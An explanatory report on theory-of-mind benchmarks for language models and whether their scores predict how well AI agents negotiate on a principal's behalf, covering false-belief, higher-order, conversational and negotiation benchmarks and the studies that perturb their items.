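# Do Theory-of-Mind Benchmarks Predict How Well AI Agents Negotiate on Someone's Behalf?

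## What the tests measure and what a delegated negotiator has to do

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend, and to use that understanding. Psychologists have tested it in children for more than forty years, and since about 2022 researchers have asked the same kinds of questions of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a standard set of these questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right.

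Language models have started to negotiate for people. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes users who hand an AI agent a refund dispute, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The person or organisation the agent represents is its principal, and a negotiation it conducts for that principal is a delegated negotiation. Good negotiators work out what the other side wants and believes, so a high theory-of-mind score seems to be evidence that a model will negotiate well. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the test resembles delegated negotiation.

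### The false-belief test

The classic item is the Sally–Anne task, which Leslie (2000) describes roughly as follows. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look in the basket. To reach this answer by reasoning, a child or a model has to keep track of both where the marble is (the box) and where Sally last saw it (the basket), and answer with the second. Sally's belief must be false because, if Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who ignored Sally's mind and pointed at the marble would also pass.

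Leslie points out that predicting where Sally will look takes her desire as well as her belief. She looks in the basket because she thinks the marble is there and she wants it. Readers of the story already know that she wants the marble, and they have seen the whole scene, including the part she missed. A negotiator starts with neither advantage. The main thing to find out is what the other side wants, and the only evidence is what they say and offer.

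### Orders of belief

Test designers make such items harder by asking what one person thinks another person thinks. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built around this idea, defines the order of a question as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer it. "Where is the marble really?" is zeroth order because it isn't about anyone's mental state. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second.

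In the story as Leslie tells it, the first-order and second-order questions have the same answer, the basket. The answers differ if Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble and Anne does not notice her. Sally then knows the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. HI-TOM's questions nest beliefs in this way up to the fourth order, in stories where five characters enter and leave rooms.

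In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count the test-taker's own mental state as the first order, so their orders are one higher than those of He and colleagues. For example, their sixth-order inference is fifth order by He and colleagues' count. This report uses the lower count unless otherwise noted, because it is easier to keep in mind.

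Ordinary bargaining involves both first-order and second-order theory of mind. "The dealer wants cash this month" is a first-order thought. "The dealer thinks I want the oven by Friday" is a second-order thought, and a buyer who hides her hurry is trying to influence that belief.

### Four parties, two of whom talk

Suppose a café owner sends an agent to buy an oven from a dealer, who also uses an agent. There are four parties, but the two agents do all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a real market that worked this way. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to haggle. Their answers went into the agents' standing instructions. The agents then posted listings and bargained in a workplace chat channel without being able to consult the employees, who met at the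 end to exchange the goods.

The café owner's agent has to understand two people under very different conditions. One is the café owner herself, who wants her agent to succeed and will answer its questions, although a short interview leaves a lot out. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with second-hand books, every participant also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare the ranking with what the agent had learned about its person's taste. This comparison measures how well an agent understands the person it represents, but it doesn't show how well the agent understands anyone else.

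The other person is the dealer, the counterpart's principal, whom the café owner's agent never meets. It learns about him only through his agent, which has reasons to withhold information and may have misunderstood him in its own brief interview. If the dealer's agent refuses to move on price, the dealer may care a lot about price, or his agent may be bluffing or have misread a passing remark. The Sally–Anne task doesn't involve this uncertainty because its narrator is always reliable.

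Liu describes a principal as giving the agent authority, private information and a stake in the outcome. In Liu's benchmark, the agent's instructions include a threshold above which it may accept an offer on its own, a limit it must never go below, and in some cases documents it may share only with permission or a fact it must not mention. The simulated opponent also reads the agent, and once the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and stays there. Liu takes the standard for judging an agent from agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, which requires loyalty, staying within one's authority, keeping confidences, candour and diligence. An agent could read the other side perfectly and still fail its principal by revealing too much.

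Psychologists designed theory-of-mind tests to compare people with one another, and much of the work on language models still compares the models with humans. That comparison is the wrong standard for delegated bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, focuses on whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, not on whether they bargain as humans do.

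### What a deal is worth

Three terms are enough to say what advancing someone's interests comes to. Private preferences are what a party wants, and how much it wants each thing, when the other side does not know. A reservation value is the worst deal a party would accept before walking away. If the dealer will not go below 4,200 dollars for the oven and the café owner will not go above 5,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Liu scores deals by their place in such a range, with the formula

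$$\frac{v - r}{v^* - r},$$

where $v$ is the value of the deal to the principal, $r$ the reservation value and $v^*$ the best value that an agent can reach while keeping to its duties. If 5,000 dollars is the best the dealer's agent can reach, a sale at 4,800 earns it 600/800, or 0.75. A sale at 4,200 earns it nothing.

When two sides negotiate only over price, one side loses each dollar the other gains. The third term, Pareto efficiency, becomes useful when they have more than one issue to settle. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

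Suppose the café owner and the dealer must agree on price and delivery date. Her kitchen is standing idle, so out of 100 points she puts 70 on fast delivery and 30 on price. He has plenty of vans and thin margins, so he puts 70 on price and 30 on slow, convenient delivery. Let $d$ and $p$ be how far delivery and price go her way, each from 0 to 1. She gets $70d + 30p$ points and he gets $30(1-d) + 70(1-p)$.

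| Settlement | Café owner | Dealer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split down the middle | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fast delivery at the dealer's price | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Slow delivery at the café owner's price | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fast delivery at the café owner's price | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fast delivery, with a quarter of the price issue going her way | 77.5 | 52.5 | 130 |

Splitting every issue evenly looks fair but wastes 40 points in total, because each side gets 50 when both could get 70 by giving up the issue they care less about. Such trades are usually called logrolling, the term Harvard's Program on Negotiation uses. The 70–70 deal is Pareto-efficient, since the café owner can get more than 70 only by taking some of the price issue, where the dealer loses 7 points for every 3 she gains. A deal that gives her 100 points and him none is also efficient, because efficiency means that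 no value is wasted, regardless of who gets it.

Missing the trade can also prevent a deal altogether. If each party can get the equivalent of 55 points elsewhere, an even split is worse for both than walking away, and two agents that can only split evenly will report that no agreement was possible.

The café owner's agent can find the trade only if it has some estimate of the dealer's weights. Suppose it assumes that he also puts 70 on delivery and 30 on price, but wants the opposite on each. Their points would then add up to 100 under any agreement, so every gain for her would be a loss for him, and splitting the difference would look as reasonable as any other deal. Thompson and Hastie (1990) found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most human negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They call this the fixed-sum error and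 distinguish it from the incompatibility error, which is failing to notice that both sides want the same thing on some issue.

An agent that estimates the dealer's weights correctly has a good partner model, which is an estimate of the other side's priorities, limits and beliefs. It can use that model to benefit both sides or mainly its own. The last row of the table shows the second use, where the café owner gets fast delivery and part of the price as well. The dealer, at 52.5, still does slightly better than under an even split. The two agents do not announce their weights at the start because the other side could use them this way. If the dealer revealed that delivery hardly matters to him, he could no longer ask for much in return for fast delivery, his best bargaining chip.

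In the example, the café owner's agent needs to know what the dealer wants and how much he wants it, which is the kind of information the narrator supplies in the Sally–Anne story. The agent never has to reason about false beliefs or about anything beyond first-order mental states.

### Predictive validity

AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). On that assumption, a model that does well on theory-of-mind questions has theory of mind and can be expected to use it wherever it helps. Psychologists distinguish more carefully between a score and the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied their vocabulary to 445 language-model benchmarks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for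 claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. Predictive validity, which is one part of construct validity, is the degree to which the score forecasts performance on the task that matters.

Testing whether a benchmark predicts negotiation performance is simple in principle. Researchers would score many models on the benchmark, have each one bargain for the same principals against the same counterparts, and check whether the models with higher scores get better deals. This is worth doing because the benchmark tasks are very different from negotiating for someone. Bean and colleagues cite questions about the beliefs of characters in fictional conversations as an example of a "constructed task", meaning one invented for testing, and fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed used a complete real-world task. Scores on a constructed task may still predict performance on a real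 one, but researchers need to show that they do.

Much of the dispute about language models and theory of mind has been over whether a model that passes the tests really understands minds. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) review that dispute in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* and leave open whether the models' capacity resembles the human one. Whether the tests predict how well a model negotiates is a separate question. A model might really understand what Sally believes and still bargain badly because it concedes too early or cannot add up the points. Conversely, a model might answer by matching the story to thousands of similar ones, with no grasp of Sally at all, but its score would still predict its deals quite well if the extensive training that made it good at matching also made it good at contracts and arithmetic.

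A buyer of AI agents could use a score of that second kind, but not with much confidence. If a developer trained a model specifically on false-belief stories, its score would rise without any improvement in the deals it made. The score might also add nothing to what any test of general ability already shows, so a fair trial of predictive validity has to control for general ability.

### The links between a score and a deal

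For a theory-of-mind score to forecast a deal because of theory of mind, four things have to hold one after another.

1. *The model solves the item by tracking minds.* It answers "basket" because it has kept Sally's belief apart from the marble's location. The alternative is recall: van Duijn and colleagues point out that the standard stories are all over the internet with their answers, and so probably in most models' training data.
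2. *The skill carries over to preferences.* A model that can follow who saw the marble move can also work out, from a few rounds of offers through an intermediary, that the dealer cares more about price than about delivery.
3. *The inference guides action.* Having worked this out, the agent proposes fast delivery at the dealer's price instead of splitting both issues. Researchers call correct answers about another's mind literal theory of mind, and actions that suit the particular other party functional theory of mind.
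4. *The action pays.* The dealer's agent recognises the offer as a good one and accepts it, and enough of the gain goes to the café owner. An agent that finds the trade and then concedes most of the extra value has done more for the dealer than for its principal.

Even if every link in the chain is strong, the relationship between the score and the deal weakens with each step. In the simplest statistical model of a chain, each stage depends linearly on only the one before it, so the correlations multiply. Four links with a correlation of 0.8 each, which is high for anything to do with behaviour, give a correlation of about 0.41 between the score and the deal, enough to account for about 17 per cent of the variation in deals. If the links turned out to be weak but the scores still predicted deals well, the most likely explanation would be that general ability was raising both.

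## How false-belief, higher-order and conversational benchmarks are built and scored

Researchers have turned the Sally–Anne task into benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of items, usually by generating the stories with a script or a language model. Most items are short false-belief stories, longer stories with more deeply nested beliefs, or conversations in which someone misses part of what the others say. NegotiationToM, the benchmark closest to negotiating on someone's behalf, uses transcripts of people bargaining.

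### False-belief stories

Later benchmarks follow the design of ToMi, which Le, Boureau and Nickel published in 2019. A script fills a template with names, objects and containers, and the model has to identify where an object is, where one character thinks it is, or where one character thinks another will look for it. The average ToMi story has about nine lines, fewer than three characters and two containers, by He and colleagues' count. A model that picks one of two containers at random is right half the time.

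*XToM* (2025), a multilingual set of theory-of-mind tests, includes results for a late-2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on translated ToMi stories. In Chinese, GPT-4o correctly answered every question about the object's real location, 94 per cent of the second-order belief questions and only 70 per cent of the first-order ones. The French and Japanese results show the same pattern. Second-order questions should be harder because they involve deeper nesting, so something else about these items must be affecting the score.

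Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) objected in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* that ToMi stories are often unclear about who saw what. They built an alternative, BigToM, in which paired versions of a story differ in a single known respect. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a cappuccino, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, and the model is asked what she believes is in the pitcher.

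GPT-4 wrote the sentences for 200 such stories, and the researchers combined them in 25 ways to get 5,000 items. A model gets credit for the version in which Noor misses the swap only if it also correctly answers the version in which she sees it. Without this rule, a model that overlooked the swap would answer "oat milk" and be right by accident.

Noor's is a forward question, which requires inferring her belief from what she saw. BigToM also has backward questions, where the belief must be inferred from an action. In one, a pearl diver named Mei spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The story doesn't mention whether she saw the octopus, but her dive suggests that she still expects a pearl.

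GPT-4 passed both versions of the forward belief question for up to 97 per cent of the stories, but both versions of the backward belief question for only 40 per cent. People also found backward questions hard, answering 82 per cent correctly when the character's belief was true and 72 per cent when it was false. The backward questions most resemble negotiation, where the café owner's agent has to work out what the dealer wants from what the dealer's agent offers.

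*Jev-ToM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 65 per cent on 400 BigToM questions about beliefs and 92 per cent on 200 questions about applying a mental state. Three years earlier, GPT-4 scored far above 65 per cent on forward belief questions. The newer score probably reflects a harder mix of questions or a different prompt rather than a decline. A BigToM score means little unless the reader knows which questions were used.

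Negotiators need to keep their own knowledge apart from someone else's, which is the skill false-belief stories test. Suppose another supplier has just offered the café owner the same oven for 4,500 dollars. Her agent has to remember that the dealer's agent doesn't know this and will go on bargaining as if she had no alternative. But Noor's story, like the Sally–Anne task, doesn't require anyone to discover what the character wants, because its second sentence mentions the cappuccino.

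### Higher-order stories

HI-TOM has harder stories than ToMi as well as deeper questions. Each story has five characters and about seven containers, and in half the stories characters also make misleading claims to one another. One story goes roughly like this. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella are in a workshop with a pear in a red chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte and Benjamin go out after her. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, puts it back in the red chest and leaves. Outside, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer.

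In one of the stories written by He and colleagues, the correct answer to "Where does Isabella think the pear is?" is the red chest, because she put it there. The correct answer to "Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" is the blue drawer, because Aiden has just said it is there. The rules attached to every story state that speakers assume their listeners believe them. Under the same rules, listeners actually believe a claim only if the speaker left the room after they did, so Aiden fools Charlotte but not Isabella.

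Besides ordinary accuracy, He and colleagues report joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also correctly answered every lower-order question about the same story. A model that names the correct container on a third-order question but fails the first-order one has probably guessed. GPT-4 answered just under 60 per cent of the questions correctly in 2023. Its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on zeroth-order questions to nearly zero on fourth-order ones, and the model did worse when characters misled one another.

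Street and colleagues got very different results using seven handwritten stories of about 200 words each. Test-takers judge 20 statements per story as true or false. Half are about what characters think or want, and half are about plain facts, in sentences of matching complexity. This helps separate failures to understand minds from failures to follow the story. The researchers left the items out of their paper to keep them out of future models' training data.

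GPT-4 got 89 per cent of the mental-state statements right, and people got 90. On the deepest statements, fifth order by the count used here, GPT-4 scored 93 per cent and people 82, which the paper's abstract describes as exceeding adult performance. But each of those two scores comes from only 14 statements presented in four ways. GPT-4 got 52 of the 56 right and people got 46, a difference that the researchers' own test did not find significant. The researchers collected nearly 30,000 survey responses, with each person judging one statement, and counted the majority's answer as the human answer, so the human score is not that of a typical person.

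GPT-4 did worse on third-order statements (73 per cent) than on fifth-order ones, which again suggests that depth does not reliably predict difficulty. The near-zero joint accuracy on HI-TOM and the 93 per cent here come from versions of the same model, but the two tests differ in story length, answer format, scoring and content, so neither number is a general measure of GPT-4's higher-order theory of mind.

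Bluffs like Aiden's are common in bargaining, and HI-TOM does test whether a model can follow one. In a negotiation, though, nobody gives the model a rule about whom to believe. If the dealer's agent says another buyer is coming on Friday, the café owner's agent has to judge from incentives and earlier statements whether that buyer exists. The depth of nested beliefs a model can track matters less, since a model that fails fourth-order questions might still find the trade in the oven example.

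### Conversations

A narrator can give away the answer by stating the inference the test-taker is supposed to make, as in "Carlos did not see this, so he does not know where the apple is." People rarely spell this out in real life, so *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations without a narrator. It has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions on them. An earlier OpenAI model wrote the conversations, and human workers checked them.

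In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her new dog is a golden retriever. The test question is what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is, and the correct answer is that she doesn't know. The wrong answer, that she believes it is a golden retriever, shares more words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose it.

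Kim and colleagues ask about each such fact in six ways. The model has to describe Kailey's belief in its own words, choose it from two options, list everyone who could answer the question about the breed, list everyone who knows that the dog is a golden retriever, and say yes or no to whether each person could answer and whether each person knows. All six depend on knowing who heard what. The strictest score gives credit only if the model answers every question in the set correctly. They left out the free-form question when comparing models with people.

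Computer science graduate students got 87.5 per cent of the sets entirely right, though they answered only 32. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 26.6 per cent in June 2023 and 14.8 per cent when the researchers retested the same version that October. In June, even without that prompt, it scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions alone. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers correctly in one format but fails in another that requires the same reasoning. When models listed who knew something, their most common mistake was to include people who had been out of the room.

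An agent with that weakness could harm its principal. The café owner's agent talks with her in private and with the dealer's agent in a shared channel. If it loses track of which conversation contained her 5,000-dollar limit, it may mention the limit as though everyone knew it. FANToM tests for this kind of mistake better than the story benchmarks do, but its conversations are small talk in which nobody has a reason to hide anything and people announce when they leave and come back.

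### Where models stand now

Most of these scores belong to models from 2023 and 2024. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) includes newer ones. It tests 22 models on about 8,500 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task, most adapted from psychology and a few newly invented. Each model answered each four-option question five times, with the options in different orders, so that a habit of choosing "A" would not help. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80.

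The instructions required an answer without any written reasoning, so these figures may understate what the same models can do when they can write out their reasoning. GPT-5.1's figures may also be biased upward, because it wrote most of the questions and proposed answers to them. Although people checked every item, a model may find its own questions easier than another model's.

On the task types that earlier benchmarks already covered, the 22 models' average accuracy was 90 to 100 per cent on most questions. If every leading model gets nearly everything right, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise and cannot be used to predict which model will negotiate better, even if theory of mind is the reason it does.

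Scores varied more between models on the newly added tasks. Questions about what another person can see from where they stand were the hardest, with a median accuracy of about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on recognising hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on judging whether someone knows about a thing they have not seen. Accuracy was on average about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

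The models' weakness on the "yummy-yucky" task bears more directly on bargaining. The task tests whether the test-taker understands that different people like different things. The human annotators agreed on every answer, but the models averaged about 60 per cent, with the smallest Llama 2 model under 20. An agent that assumes the dealer wants what its own side wants will miss the chance to trade delivery for price. The average includes several small, old models, so it is weak evidence about the models a company would deploy today.

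Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are static, whereas people in a live interaction keep revising what they think of one another. None of the 46 tasks requires a model to gather more evidence about someone before answering.

### NegotiationToM

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is built from CaSiNo, a collection of written negotiations between pairs of people who play neighbours at a campsite. Each pair has to divide nine extra packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Before the conversation, each participant receives a ranking of the three goods as high, medium and low priority. The participants then chat, explain their needs, make offers and try to persuade each other.

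The benchmark covers 395 of these negotiations, with 4,618 utterances. For each utterance, the model reads the conversation up to that round and answers questions about three things:

- *Desire:* what are this camper's high, medium and low priorities?
- *Belief:* what does this camper think the other one's priorities are?
- *Intention:* what is the utterance meant to do, for example build rapport, find out the other side's preferences, appeal to fairness or play down the other side's needs?

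This comes to about 13,800 questions if each three-part ranking counts as one. "Not given" is a possible answer for every priority, and it is usually correct early in a conversation.

In the published sample dialogue, the correct answers change as the campers talk. In the first two rounds they only ask each other what they need, so every priority in the answer key is "not given". In the third, camper A says that the forest is close by and that A's group cares more about food than firewood. Camper B replies, "I really need food too", adds that water doesn't matter much, and asks for all the firewood, two packages of food and one of water. A's priorities in the key are now food, water, firewood, and B's are food, firewood, water. In the fourth round B asks for three packages of firewood, one of food and one of water, and firewood becomes B's top priority in the key.

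#### Scores

A ranking counts as correct only if all three priorities are right. Since an utterance can have several intentions, the intention questions use an F1 score, which falls when a model misses an intention or adds a wrong one. Chan and colleagues also report how often a model answers all three kinds of question correctly at the same point in a dialogue, and how often it gets every ranking right throughout a dialogue. The models in the table reasoned step by step before answering.

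| Measure (out of 100) | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 63.3 | 50.1 | 91.1 |
| Belief | 58.2 | 40.5 | 91.1 |
| Intention (F1) | 34.9 | 39.9 | 83.8 |
| All three right at the same point | 2.8 | 3.7 | 43.8 |
| Desires right throughout a dialogue | 17.7 | 6.1 | 75.4 |
| Beliefs right throughout a dialogue | 14.2 | 4.1 | 75.4 |

Both models date from 2023, and current ones would very probably do better, but the table still shows how the measures behave. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on single questions and 14 per cent on whole dialogues, which average six rounds and must be completed without a mistake. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 58 per cent of the time would complete only about 4 per cent of dialogues. GPT-4's errors were therefore concentrated in some dialogues rather than spread evenly across them.

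People got all three kinds of question right less than half the time. The intention labels are evidently debatable, so a model's low score on that measure partly reflects disagreement with the answer key.

The models' most common error on desires and beliefs was choosing the wrong items. They often named an item at random when the conversation had not yet revealed the priority. An agent that did this with a dealer would base its offers on a guess about the dealer's priorities when it could have asked about them.

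#### The effect of the question's wording

Chan and colleagues also tried three ways of asking for the same ranking, this time without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 scored 20 per cent on desire when it gave the order as a single ranked answer, 40 per cent with a separate prompt for each priority, and 63 per cent with all three questions in one prompt. Its belief scores were 17, 37 and 58 per cent respectively.

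In the separate format, GPT-4 sometimes correctly put water first and food last, then answered that the camper's middle priority was not given, failing to infer by elimination that it was firewood, the only good left. The 43-point gap between the best and worst formats is larger than the 28-point gap between GPT-4 and people. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers phrased the question before they treat a score on this test as a measure of a model's social understanding.

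#### What the answer key records

Chan and colleagues base the answer key on the order of priorities conveyed so far in the conversation, not on the priorities the campers were given. Five graduate students read the dialogues round by round and wrote down what each camper seemed to want. Their agreement was high (a Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 79 per cent), though lower for the middle priority than for the top one.

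In the sample dialogue, the answer key changes B's ranking between the third and fourth rounds. B's assigned priorities never changed, so at least one of those rankings is wrong about B's actual priorities. In the fourth round, Camper A offers to give up two food packages in return for two water packages and all of the firewood. The key still ranks food first and firewood last for A, because the annotators went by what A had said earlier. Either the offer or A's earlier remark about the forest may have been a bluff.

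Scoring this way avoids unfairly penalizing a model for saying it can't tell the assigned priorities in the first round, when no reader could know them. But if a camper misleads the annotators, their mistake goes into the answer key, and a model that correctly identifies the camper's real priorities loses the point. A perfect score therefore shows that a model interprets the record as careful people do, but not that it has found out what the other side wants. Testing whether it has would require a comparison with the counterpart's private preferences, like the one in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026).

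The belief questions are also less demanding than they look. In every round of the sample dialogue, each camper's belief about what the other wants matches what the other has conveyed. Both have read the whole conversation, so neither is missing information as Sally is. If this is typical, the belief questions mostly repeat the desire questions in different words, which may be why people's scores on the two are identical. The models' lower scores on belief would then come from the more complicated wording.

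#### What a negotiator needs besides

NegotiationToM tests more of what a negotiating agent has to do than any of the story benchmarks. The speakers are real people with something at stake, they reveal their priorities a little at a time, and some of what they say is tactical. A model that does well can read a transcript and report what each speaker seems to want, which the café owner's agent has to do after every message from the dealer's side.

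A ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. In the oven example, with weights of 70 and 30, trading was worth 40 points more than splitting everything evenly. If the weights had been 51 and 49, the rankings would have been the same, but trading would have been worth only 2 points more. None of the questions concerns a reservation value either, so a model could score perfectly without being able to predict when the other side would walk away.

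The campers also speak for themselves, so the model never has to allow for an agent that has misunderstood its principal.

Chan and colleagues describe the benchmark as passive because the model only observes, reading questions and offers that others chose to make. They say an active test would put the model into the negotiation, where it would have to communicate with the other party and choose a strategy. The model could then ask about firewood in the first round instead of waiting for the subject to come up, but a badly chosen question might reveal its own side's priorities.

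## Do high scores survive changes to the test items?

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly without keeping track of what anyone believes. For example, the rule "name the container that held the object before its last move" doesn't refer to Sally or anyone else, but it gives the correct answer, "basket", for the Sally–Anne story. It also works for every other story with that plot, whatever the names and objects. A model that has seen thousands of such stories could learn a rule like this. It could also remember the answers if its training data included the tests, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes as likely for GPT-4.

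Researchers use perturbations to tell shortcuts from belief tracking. A perturbation is a small change to a test item that either changes the right answer or should leave it unchanged. For example, in the version where Sally watches through the window, the right answer is "box", but the rule still gives "basket".

The difference matters because real negotiations don't repeat the plots of textbook test stories. A habit of checking who has seen or heard what would help the café owner's agent in any negotiation, while a rule about containers would not.

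### Ullman's alterations

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had solved his false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children do. Kosinski argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have long given to children don't measure it.

In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 the story followed by "She believes that the bag is full of" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each continuation. It assigned 99 per cent to "chocolate", the right answer. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned 98 per cent to John thinking that the cat is in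 the basket.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed these two stories in eight ways. After each change, "chocolate" or the cat's old location was no longer a sensible answer, but GPT-3.5 still preferred it.

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
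| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Some of these errors depended on how the question ended. When Ullman replaced the sentence about Sam's belief with one about what she loves eating, in the transparent-bag version, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 per cent to 36. An accidental double space in an earlier version of the prompt had made it favour chocolate.

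Eight stories are a small sample, and a critic could point out that GPT-3.5 got many others right. Ullman replies with a comparison to arithmetic. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. One well-chosen unfamiliar item can reveal this problem, which doesn't show up in an average over familiar items. A negotiating agent will mostly face unfamiliar situations, since each deal has its own mixture of people, goods and messages.

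### Better on the originals, worse on the variants

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up hints from his owner. They tested 15 models on six kinds of social-reasoning task and wrote 183 new examples based on Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations.

On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly. Its score fell to 83 per cent when someone had told the character about the move, to 69 per cent when the question was about the other person, and to zero when the containers were transparent or "in" was changed to "on". An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better on three of these changes, scoring 94 per cent on questions about the other person, 67 per cent with transparent containers and 71 per cent with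 "on" instead of "in".

Each of these categories contains few examples, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The overall pattern still casts doubt on ranking models by their scores. GPT-4 scores near the top on the standard stories, but on three of the variants it scores below a model it had replaced.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might still answer as if the story followed the familiar plot. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a story in which everyone knows where the cat is rarely appears in training data. Developers also train recent models to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant. A model might then answer as if a label affects what a character believes, even when the character can't read it.

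Even a genuine pass on one theory-of-mind task may not show that a language model has the wider ability. There is evidence that people who pass one such task tend to have the wider ability, which is why psychologists can use a short test. But a model may pass one task and fail the next, so a developer who wants to claim the wider ability has to test for it separately.

### What a failure does and does not show

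Altered stories can also be harder for reasons that have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with this gap could still track beliefs well if the story stated what each character had seen.

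Ullman himself has since qualified the case against the models. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman list several reasons other than weak theory of mind that a model might fail an altered story. The altered story is usually longer and may require physical reasoning or keeping track of more people. Its wording may also mislead. In one story by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive's label "confusingly" gives the wrong contents. That word will lead a reader to expect someone to be confused, and the reader may then discount the boss's explanation of what is really on the drive.

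People find the altered stories harder too. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. When they also gave people altered stories, human scores fell, though the models still did significantly worse than people. Ullman's argument assumed that people would have no trouble with such changes.

Kosinski's later work also addresses part of the criticism. In the version he published in 2024, he counted a task as solved only if the model solved both the false-belief story and matched stories in which the character's belief is true. A model that always named the old location would therefore have solved no tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about the level of six-year-olds.

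Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Kosinski and Strachan ask whether a model gives the same answers as people. Ullman altered the test items to find out whether it reaches those answers by the kind of process people use. A model could give the same answers as people through a different process, so both sides may be right about the same model.

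The café owner needs her agent to be right in situations the tests don't cover, however it reaches its answers. The cause of a failure matters to her because it suggests where the agent will fail again. Misunderstanding transparent plastic may never matter when the agent is buying an oven, but giving too much weight to whatever a text emphasises is riskier, because the dealer's agent chooses what to emphasise.

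### Stories built to make a model fail

Ullman chose not to publish a systematic way to alter test items. He argued that developers could train a model on the altered items until it stopped failing, without anyone better understanding what it had learned. By contrast, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built ExploreToM, a program that keeps generating new stories designed to make a particular model fail.

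A language model first proposes a setting with characters, rooms and objects. A program then assembles a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. Each action has rules that update what every character knows, so the program can work out the answers without using a language model. A character may also watch in secret, or be distracted by a phone and miss what happens in front of everyone.

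The program extends a plot a few actions at a time and gives each partial story $s$ a value to be minimised,

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g$ is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly. The second term, $h$, is low if random continuations of the story often satisfy the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. The search therefore moves towards stories that are usable and that the model gets wrong. When a person checked 100 of the program's answers, 99 were right.

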